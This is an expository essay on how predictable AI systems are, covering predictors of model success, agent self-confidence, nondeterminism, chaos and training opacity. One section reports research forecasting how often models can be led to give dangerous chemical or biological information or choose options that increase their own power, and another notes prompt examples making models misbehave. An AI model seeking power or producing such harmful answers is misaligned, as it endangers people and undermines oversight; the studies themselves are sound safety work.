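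Another problem is that $Q$ is an average. Suppose one journey in 10,000 ends in a fatal crash. A predictor that always outputs "no crash" has a Brier score of 0.0001, and perfect foresight would score 0. Anyone choosing between predictors by their average scores could easily overlook so small a difference. The authors reply in a footnote that a predictor works on single cases, so people can apply it to many cases and look for the worst. That only helps if the predictor is accurate about rare disasters, for which it will have had the fewest examples. It helps even less when an attacker chooses the cases.

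I think the most serious objection is that training a predictor, or even scoring one, requires records of how the system did in similar conditions. The authors agree that trained predictors need results for individual cases. They mention that language models have predicted other models' success without special training. This may reduce the need for training data, but checking those predictions still requires actual outcomes. If conditions change, the measured value of $Q$ describes the old conditions. The paper treats whether predictability survives large-scale deployment as one of the field's big challenges.

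### People as predictors

Users make predictions of this kind every day, but they weren't very good at it with earlier chatbots. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, found that models failed more often on questions that people rated difficult. The ratings were therefore informative, but according to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, people made poor use of that information when they tried to spot the errors.

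Dreyfuss and Raux, whose experiments the same paper describes, found one reason for this. People judged an AI system as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question they thought easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question, though neither result was much evidence of the system's real strengths. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, which they could have matched by answering 50% every time, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor.

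### Models that predict other models

Software can do better, at least on exam-style questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

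They first wrote 18 scales to describe what each question demands, covering things like logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating recorded how hard it is to guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published tests, or benchmarks.

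Fifteen language models then answered the questions. The weakest got 10% right and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from the 19 ratings alone whether the model would answer a question correctly. A random forest combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. They compared this predictor with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model that they trained further to predict the result from the question's text.

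They tested the predictor in three settings of increasing difficulty: new questions from tasks it had trained on, tasks it had never seen, and benchmarks it had never seen. The table gives the AUROC and calibration error for each, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

| What was new to the predictor | Forest using the 19 ratings | Forest using a summary of the words | Further-trained language model |
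|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| The tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| The benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar questions, the ratings discriminate no better than a language model that reads the question, but they took only 4 seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip. The ratings' advantage grows as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the summary of the words does slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learned which words went with success in the old benchmarks. The average accuracy normally published for a benchmark always has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability.

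An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but not very reassuring. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The drop was largest for the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 between the easiest and hardest tests, while for GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't do this, it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826.

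Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of varied data, including too few questions hard enough that the best models get them wrong. They expect better coverage to raise the scores for new benchmarks to the level for familiar ones. That's plausible, since calibration stayed fairly good throughout, but it's still a hypothesis. The most accurate model in the study was o1, so the results are little evidence about the much stronger models released since. The scales also don't cover images or robotics.

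For longer tasks, a single feature can predict an AI agent's chance of success well. In HCAST, a set of software and cybersecurity tasks, that feature is the time a human expert needs for the task. The agent's chance of success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve as the logarithm of that time increases.

### Forecasting what has never happened yet

Predictors trained on successes and failures need examples of failure. A developer who tests a thousand queries and gets only safe answers has none, but the model may later receive billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from such a test.

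Their method relies on the fact that the model samples its answers at random, so a query that produced a refusal might produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For one particular harmful answer, they can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For harmful answers in general, they have to sample many answers to the same query and count how many are harmful.

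They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries, $n$, increases. A branch of statistics that deals with extremes, and is also used for things like floods, suggests this relationship for large $n$:

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from fitting a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. As a rough illustration, suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the tenth worst, which is roughly the worst in 100, has a probability of $10^{-6}$. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 then shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If that continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of roughly 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of about 1 in 60.

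Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on Anthropic's models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the numbers of queries they tried. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

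They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and forecast how likely the worst of them were to make it choose a bad option in a multiple-choice question, such as one that increased its own power. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

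This partly answers the complaint about averages, because it forecasts extreme cases. But a margin of a factor of ten in either direction is wide. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. In a smaller test that checked sampled answers for a telltale keyword, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The experiments never went beyond a thousand times the size of the original test. Jones and colleagues believe the method would extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested it at that scale. They also assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test, which won't be true of people who adapt their requests based on which ones succeed.

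### Agents that rate their own work

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a company database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured four aspects of agents' reliability. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out the same way, and robustness is whether performance holds up under faults, format changes and rewording. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results, and safety is how often and how badly the agent breaks rules.

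The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning problems, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. It did every task five times. After each attempt, the agent stated how confident it was that it had succeeded. Its predictability score was 1 minus the Brier score of those confidence levels.

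Calibration was poor in many early models and has improved noticeably in recent ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that training on human feedback had made earlier language models worse at estimating their own chances of success. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. A well-calibrated agent with poor discrimination may give confidence scores that match its overall success rate of about 80% without indicating which tasks it gets right.

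In this study, the agent itself makes the prediction, after doing the work. That's fine for a research question, where a user can discard a doubtful answer, but it's less helpful if the agent has already refunded the wrong customer. Someone deciding whether to hand over the task needs a forecast beforehand, and the study doesn't measure how good such forecasts would be.

The consistency results do put a limit on such forecasts. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its runs on some task, Rabanser and colleagues define its consistency on that task as $(2p-1)^2$. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The lowest Brier score that anyone can expect without knowing how a particular run will go is $p(1-p)$, and a little algebra connects the two:

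$$p(1-p) = \frac{1 - (2p-1)^2}{4}$$

So an agent with a consistency of 0.6 has a floor of 0.1, however much the predictor knows about the task. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $p$. Consistency was low across all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

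Overall reliability, which they calculate as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over the two years, and mostly on τ-bench. But two benchmarks are too few to support a general conclusion, and the 26 tasks from τ-bench are very few for measuring discrimination. If a strong agent fails on only four of them, its discrimination score depends almost entirely on how confident it happened to be about those four.

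The corrected set has only 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, such as wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one, predictability improved more noticeably than any other aspect of reliability. An agent that solves a task and says so confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Zhou and colleagues likewise suspect that imperfect questions and automatic grading lowered their predictors' scores. Some of the unpredictability these studies measure may therefore come from flaws in the tests.

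## Randomness, chaos and complexity

If an agent completes a task in three runs out of five, even someone with a perfect answer key can't say beforehand whether it will succeed on the next run. People attribute this kind of variation to AI systems being random, chaotic, uncomputable or complex, and often use the words interchangeably. But a fair die is random without being complicated, and a one-line rule can be chaotic without any randomness. The differences matter to operators because they can often turn off a system's randomness, but they can't remove the other people and programs it interacts with.

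### Chance

The most obvious source of variation in a chatbot's answers is sampling, the random draw by which the software picks each token. On most computers, the software gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the draw isn't pure chance. Someone who knew the seed, the model and the prompt could in principle reproduce every draw, though the draws look random to a user who doesn't know the seed.

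A model served over the internet can answer the same question differently even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the token with the highest score. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the scores, and with them which token is picked.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the last digits, and a large network does billions of additions for every token.

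*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation in a model's scores for identical requests to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its additions. The last digits of one user's scores therefore depend on how many other people send requests at the same moment. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips that run these models, because a chip's cores work in parallel and might finish in a different order each time. The paper rejects this explanation because multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time.

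The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

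In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, though the engineers had put little effort into making it fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a second serving program that uses the same idea to make its output deterministic, and reports two separate training runs that produced identical curves.

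This variation comes from the user's ignorance more than from chance. An operator who recorded every request, and how the server grouped them, could reproduce any answer, but the user can't because she doesn't see other people's requests.

A change in a model's wording doesn't always change its final answer. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) gave a model 256 school maths problems with sampling off, once in batches of 16 and once in batches of eight. The final answer changed in 2.3% of cases. In three models that write out long reasoning, tested with sampling on, the same change in batch size altered between 10% and 22% of answers. But these answers changed only when the model ran out of its allotted tokens in at least one of the two runs, and never in the 477 cases where it finished both. Jones doesn't treat this as settled, because 17% of one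 model's answers still changed when it was allowed more tokens.

### Sensitive dependence

The standard example of chaos is the logistic map, which turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then about 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. Everyone who starts from exactly 0.3 gets the same sequence.

Now suppose a forecaster's starting value is wrong by one part in ten billion. The error shrinks on some steps and nearly quadruples on others, but on average it doubles. After 10 steps it is typically about one ten-millionth, after 20 about one ten-thousandth, and after 30 about 0.1:

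$$10^{-10} \times 2^{30} \approx 0.107$$

A few steps later the forecast is worthless. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately would help for only about ten more steps.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, describe a chaotic system as a deterministic one that never settles into repetition and in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two starting points differ by $\delta(0)$, then after $t$ steps they differ by roughly

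$$\delta(t) \approx \delta(0)\, e^{\lambda t}$$

until the gap is as large as the system allows. The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. For this logistic map it is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

The map also has an exact formula. If the starting value is $\sin^2\theta$, each step doubles the angle, so the value after $n$ steps is $\sin^2(2^n\theta)$. Anyone who knows $\theta$ to about 300,000 decimal places can compute the millionth step directly, without working out the ones in between. The forecaster therefore has a method and plenty of computing power, and fails only because she doesn't know the starting value precisely enough.

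A frozen neural network's starting point is known exactly, but rounding can still introduce small differences. In ordinary text, these usually don't change which token is chosen. If "late" scores 2 and "here" scores 1, a disturbance of 0.001 does not change the text, but if they score 1.5001 and 1.5000, it can change the word and everything after it.

Jaca and colleagues saw this pattern in a small reasoning model with sampling turned off. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt and compared the resulting runs. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first, and the gap between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged. The researchers also limited how many earlier tokens the model could use. With a medium limit, the altered prompt passed out of range before any token had changed, and the runs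 never diverged.

Jaca and colleagues consider these the hallmarks of chaos, but they couldn't get a robust Lyapunov exponent, because the gap grew in jumps instead of smoothly. They also followed generated text in only one model. They certainly found sensitivity, but it differs from that of the logistic map, in which nothing wipes out an error.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested much smaller changes on two models, the larger with 20 billion parameters. Most of the changes had no effect because rounding removed them, but a few made the model's internal state jump. Using more digits moved the point at which this happened but didn't prevent it.

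The researchers then adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens were almost tied, and mapped which one won under changes no larger than a hundred-millionth. Neighbouring points on the map had different winners about 16% of the time. Islam and colleagues had to construct this tie, because the leading token normally has a clear lead. On prompts from two standard test sets, tiny changes barely moved the average gap between the top two scores. So rounding matters mostly where the model is nearly undecided. (Rewording a prompt is a far larger change, and a question of robustness.)

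The best evidence of true chaos comes from a modified system. Jones (not the Jones of the rare-behaviour forecasts) fed a model the weighted average of all its possible next tokens instead of a single token, so that small differences could survive from step to step. Some recent reasoning methods use this kind of feedback. At each step, the model received the same prompt and only the latest average. Depending on the temperature and on a fixed shift applied to the model's internal state, the loop either repeated a phrase such as "is it" forever or behaved chaotically, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. In the smallest model, between 6% and 15% of the settings were chaotic, depending on the prompt. Jones also found chaos in a model with 70 billion parameters.

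When Jones changed only how the server batched the calculations, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. But ordinary text generation is a different system, as Jones points out, and chaos in the loop seems to have little bearing on ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, the model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that produced a chaotic loop, but this difference disappeared once Jones controlled for the difficulty of the problems.

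### Rice's theorem

Some limits on prediction would remain even if calculations had no rounding errors. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property. This result applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

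To see how the proof works, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "boom". For any program, we could write a new one that runs it with its output hidden and then prints "boom". The new program prints the word only if the old one finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. It follows from a proof Turing published in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

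Rice's theorem rules out a single method for verifying what every program will do. It leaves open methods that work for many programs and sometimes return "don't know", so it doesn't prove that nobody can verify what an AI system will do, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. It also doesn't imply that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, a one-line program that prints "hello" will never print "boom".

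A language model with fixed parameters and a cap on the length of its inputs and answers is a bounded system. If sampling is off and the arithmetic is fixed, trying every permitted input is guaranteed to show whether the model ever writes a certain sentence. For inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are around $10^{5{,}000}$ possibilities, which is far too many to try. A cleverer analysis of the parameters might avoid most of these trials, but Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such an analysis exists.

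The theorem comes closer to applying when an agent writes and runs its own programs, because what the agent will do can then depend on what an arbitrary program will do. Even then, if those programs have a time limit, someone can answer the question by running them until the time is up.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed another limit on prediction. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a given number of steps is to work through them all. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Wolfram saw such processes as the root of people's apparent inability to model complex systems.

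Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule sets the new value for each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Some produce rows that quickly freeze or repeat, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most rules with complex patterns are irreducible. Rule 110 can carry out any calculation that a computer can, given the right starting row. It was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible.

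Rule 110 and the logistic map are hard to predict for opposite reasons. With Rule 110, a forecaster can know the starting row of zeros and ones exactly but still has to work through every step. With the logistic map, she can skip the steps but can't know the starting value precisely enough.

A forecaster whose computer runs twice as fast as an irreducible process will still know the result in advance. The proof for rule 110 doesn't apply to trained neural networks. Even if some network's exact output were irreducible, a method that needs less computation might still predict whether that output is correct, as Zhou and colleagues' predictors do, imperfectly.

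### Interacting parts

Suppose two online shops sell the same book and let software set the price. Every morning, the first shop's program charges 1% less than the second shop. The second shop relies on its better reviews, so every afternoon its program charges 25% more than the first. Each rule is sensible, and each owner understands her own. Together the rules multiply the price by $0.99 \times 1.25 = 1.2375$ a day, so a £20 book costs about £12,000 after 30 days.

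Nothing here is random, chaotic or hard to compute. Anyone who sees both rules can predict the result with a pocket calculator, but neither owner can predict it from her own program. This is what people usually mean when they say that a complex system's behaviour isn't readable from its parts. The parts do determine the behaviour, but only when someone considers them together, and often nobody has all of them. When the parts are language models and human customers, nobody has the customers' rules in any form. (Training also involves billions of interacting parameters, but with a single developer in charge.)

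The batching experiment is a mild real example, in which strangers' requests change one another's answers without anyone intending it. Jones provides another, in which two copies of the chaotic loop influenced each other. The behaviour of a single copy was enough to predict roughly how fast the difference between the two would grow, but not whether they would synchronise, which also depended on how they started, how long they ran and what pattern they reached.

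Evidence from agents that do useful work together is weaker. Islam and colleagues cite figures from earlier papers on AutoGen and MetaGPT, two frameworks in which several language-model agents share a task. Reportedly, 23% of collaborative tasks failed to converge with AutoGen, and 31% of planning tasks with MetaGPT gave results that weren't reproducible on identical hardware. The AutoGen figure is a failure rate, and those failures may have been expected. The MetaGPT figure is more relevant to unpredictability, but interaction between agents may not be the cause, since single models also give different answers to the same question.

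Islam and colleagues first suggest that rounding errors might cause such failures, but in their discussion section they write as if rounding did cause them. Their experiments used one model at a time, so they never tested this. Agents can also disagree because they misread each other, or because one passes on a mistake that the rest accept.

Forecasts that are reliable for separate systems can also fail when the systems interact. If 1,000 agents each fail 3% of the time, independently of one another, usually between 20 and 40 will fail. If they all rely on the same web page and somebody edits it, anywhere from none to all 1,000 could fail, even though each agent still fails 3% of the time on average over many days.

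### Predictable in outline

People rarely need to know everything a complex system will do. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about $10^{25}$ air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the office manager can still predict the temperature.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how far this idea goes with Wolfram's 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and summarised each block with a single symbol, which throws away detail. They then looked for a simpler description, a new rule that works on the summaries alone. The new rule has to satisfy

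$$C\big(f_A^{N}(a)\big) = f_B\big(C(a)\big)$$

where $a$ is the starting row, $f_A$ the original rule, $C$ the summary and $f_B$ the new rule. In words, running the original for $N$ steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into blocks of three and summarised each block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The summaries then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink from both ends. We can predict that a stretch of 30 cells will be gone after 15 steps without simulating the rest of the row.

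Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16 for some fundamental reason or because they ran out of computing power. A rule that has a summary isn't always predictable, since some of the summaries are themselves rules as complicated as the originals.

Their result for rule 110 is weaker than it sounds. The rule never produces the pattern 01010, so a summary that records only whether a block contains this pattern becomes all zeros after one step and stays that way. This forecast about a provably irreducible system is correct, but it contains almost no information, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge. *Prediction* overstates the result when it describes rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable from this perspective. The letter does establish that a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable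 in outline, but not that the outline will answer the question somebody cares about.

The logistic map is also predictable in outline. For almost any starting value, a third of the numbers in a long run will be below 0.25. But predicting whether the hundredth number will be below 0.25 requires knowing the starting value to about 31 decimal places.

A rough prediction is reliable when small details can't affect what it predicts. In the cellular automaton rule 146, for example, nothing outside a solid stretch of cells affects how fast the stretch shrinks. But small details may affect an AI agent's decision about whether to delete a customer's file. If the scores for "delete" and "keep" are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which the agent chooses. The company may still be able to predict how many files its agents will delete in a month.

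### Deployed systems

Nearly every deployed chatbot involves some chance, and this is the source of unpredictability that operators can do most about. But removing it makes a system repeatable, not necessarily predictable. If the pharmacy chain had switched sampling off and made the arithmetic deterministic, its chatbot would give the same answer whenever the father typed the same question. That answer might still be the adult dose, and nobody would know until someone had asked. Repeatability would mainly help the pharmacists afterwards, because they could reproduce the error and check that a correction worked.

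Deployed language models show sensitive dependence only at some points, mostly where two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. Longer answers and longer tasks create more opportunities for it to affect the result, and methods that feed averages back into the model may be more susceptible to it. The evidence doesn't support calling language models chaotic without qualification.

Rice's theorem barely applies to a chatbot with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output, and computational irreducibility might apply only to the exact text it produces. The practical limit on predicting its behavior is the amount of work needed to check so many possible inputs, which is a matter of degree and could fall.

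For agents that act among other agents and the public, interaction is probably the largest of these sources. The main reason, more than Islam and colleagues' figures, is that no developer can see the rules or next inputs of everyone else involved. Better arithmetic won't provide that information, but an operator can reduce the need for it by limiting whom an agent deals with and what it can change.

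## Learning as a source of unpredictability

Each of the two bookshop owners knew their own pricing rule but couldn't see the other's. The developer of a trained system doesn't know even her own system's rule, because nobody wrote it. She chose the examples, the loss and the training procedure, and training produced the rule.

Someone who programs a lift can check the code against a written specification that covers every floor and button. A trained system has data in place of that specification, and the data do not cover every case. Suppose a delivery robot trains on thousands of street scenes in which every stop sign is red and octagonal. A network that brakes for anything red will get a perfect score on these scenes, and so will one that brakes for anything octagonal. Both will also get a perfect score on any test scenes collected in the same way, but only the first will brake for a rectangular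 red advertisement. The data do not determine which network the developer gets, and researchers call this kind of behaviour underspecified.

### Poor coverage and overfitting

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, examine how hard it would be for someone injured by an AI system to prove their case in court. They trace the unpredictability of trained systems mainly to data that represent the problem poorly and to overfitting, which means matching the training examples so closely that the system fails on new cases. They illustrate both causes with curves.

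Suppose engineers measure a robot's stopping distance at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 degrees. The true distance is always 50 cm, but the measurements are off by 1 cm in alternating directions, so the engineers record 51, 49, 51, 49, 51 and 49. A flat line at 50 misses every point by 1 cm. A fifth-degree polynomial, which can change direction four times, passes through all six points exactly, so it has the lower error on the data. But at 7.5 degrees it gives 47.5 cm, which is further from the true distance than any measurement, and at 35 degrees it gives minus 13 cm. This is overfitting, because the curve has fitted the measurement errors.

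The flat line avoids that problem but still fails below freezing. The pavement ices over and the true distance might be three metres, but the line gives 50 cm at minus 5 degrees because the engineers never measured at such temperatures. More measurements from familiar conditions wouldn't help, as with Young's hidden switch.

When a system has only one input, it is easy to see which values the data cover. If ten measurements are enough to cover one input, covering every combination of six inputs takes a million, and a camera image has an input for every pixel. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a system that works from images will always have large gaps in its coverage.

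They call the results in such gaps totally unpredictable, which is true only of some things one might try to predict. Anyone with the formula can work out that the line gives 50 cm at minus 5 degrees, but they can't tell whether 50 cm is right without a measurement.

Overfitting is also harder to recognise in large networks than in the polynomial, because a very close fit is not a reliable warning sign. Some networks fit noisy training data closely and still do well on new cases, a surprising result known as benign overfitting. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, list it among the phenomena that researchers are working hard to explain.

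### Systems that keep learning

People often say that AI systems are unpredictable because they never stop learning. Wallach (2016) made this argument to governments discussing autonomous weapons in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. He argued that each corrected error or new feature can change how software behaves, and that only retesting will reveal how. Learning makes this worse, he said, because each new task or strategy can alter the system again. He concluded that "retesting dynamic systems that are constantly learning is impossible."

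Fernández Llorca and colleagues add practical reasons for concern. Safety regulators certify a particular version of a product, and a system that learns in use may soon differ from that version. Two identical robots sold on the same day could behave differently after a year in different homes. Learning new patterns can also suddenly erase old ones, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. An injured person would struggle to prove that a defect already existed when the robot left the factory. At the time of the paper, vehicle safety regulators had reached a preliminary consensus that cars shouldn't keep learning on the road.

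These are good reasons to be careful, but "impossible" is too strong. A developer can let a copy of the system learn, freeze it, test it, and release it only if it passes. Companies do roughly this when they release a new version. Retesting is impossible only when a system changes in use faster than anyone can test it. Otherwise it's possible but expensive, though Wallach may be right that no army would pay for it.

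The more basic objection is that frozen systems are unpredictable too. Poor coverage and overfitting arise before anyone uses the system, and the polynomial is just as wrong at 35 degrees a year later. The pharmacy's chatbot was also frozen when it recommended the adult dose. Fernández Llorca and colleagues raise this objection and argue that debates about foreseeability should focus on frozen systems, since regulators are unlikely to allow continual learning where it could endanger people. Continual learning can even make a system easier for its user to predict, as when a spam filter adapts to the user's corrections.

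Memory makes the distinction between frozen and learning systems less clear. In recurrent networks, the output depends on an internal state left behind by earlier inputs, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. A language-model assistant that keeps notes on its users and rereads them before each conversation has the same property:

$$y_t = f_\theta(x_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g_\theta(x_t, m_t)$$

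Here $x_t$ is the user's latest message, $y_t$ is the reply, and $m_t$ is the notes. The parameters $\theta$ never change, but the notes do, and the testers can try the assistant with only some of the notes it will eventually accumulate.

Text in the prompt can change a frozen model's behaviour a lot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment by Afonin and colleagues in which examples in the prompt alone made models misbehave on unrelated matters. This happened in 2% to 17% of cases when the examples were of bad medical or security advice, and never when they were of insecure code.

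It makes no difference to a user whether the parameters or the notes have changed, but it matters to the operator. The operator can read the notes, copy them to reproduce a fault, or delete them, whereas nobody can easily find and remove what a network learned on a particular day through changes to its parameters.

### Full access to the training process

A developer can inspect every part of training, including the code, the data and the starting values of all the parameters, whereas a weather forecaster can't measure every gust of wind. Stein and Raidl ask why the developer still can't predict how training will go. They use "learning opacity" to mean that we don't understand how a network's weights change during training, which they distinguish from the opacity of the finished network. They attribute learning opacity to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

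One source of unpredictability in learning is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio that drew networks' initial weights from the same type of random distribution with different settings. For one kind of network, the choice of settings made a difference of up to 12% in the error on test data. In another group's experiment, a network learned its task with one setting and failed to learn it with another. This is a looser kind of sensitivity than chaos, because the results depend mainly on the method of choosing the initial weights rather than on their exact values. Stein and Raidl accept that people could disagree about whether the changes in method were small.

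Feedback also makes training hard to foresee. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input $x$ by two weights in turn, and is supposed to produce $y$. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope in the first weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (w_1 w_2 x - y)\, w_2 x$$

The change in $w_1$ therefore depends on the current value of $w_2$, and the change in $w_2$ likewise depends on $w_1$, so each step affects the next. Mathematicians can analyse two weights, but they have struggled to find a usable theory of how individual weights move in realistic networks. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of biased designs and misused statistics.

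Finally, training is sensitive to the data and the order in which they arrive. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy shapes such as squares and circles and then moving on to more varied ones. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and the retrained network reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to mislead the network, so accidental changes probably have much smaller effects.

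Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a procedure without these features would no longer learn in the same way. Their examples support the claim that even experts often can't anticipate the results of a training choice. But a developer with full access can still find the exact result by training a copy first, provided the arithmetic is repeatable, as it was in LMSYS's two identical runs. This takes as much computation as the training itself. A forecast that uses less computation has to leave out detail, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for the right level of coarse description.

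### Forecasting from smaller models

The best-known forecast of that kind concerns the average loss. Developers train several small models, plot each one's loss on text it hasn't seen against the computing power used to train it, and extend the curve. It often follows a simple formula quite closely:

$$L(C) \approx L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with any amount of computing power, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to the small models. Suppose the loss above $L_\infty$ falls from 1 to 0.8 when the computing power grows tenfold. If the pattern holds, a thousandfold increase will reduce it to $0.8^3$, or about 0.51.

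The formula estimates how well the larger model will predict text on average, but not what it will be able to do. Better spelling and better arithmetic both lower the loss, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. If no small model has an ability, researchers have no trend from which to predict it in larger models.

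The following year, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps come from coarse methods of scoring. As Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Emergent Mirage*, a continuous measure shows the same abilities rising smoothly, though still within a narrow range. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all 30 of its tokens are right, and errors are independent of one another. The score then depends on the accuracy per token like this:

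| Accuracy per token | Share of answers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
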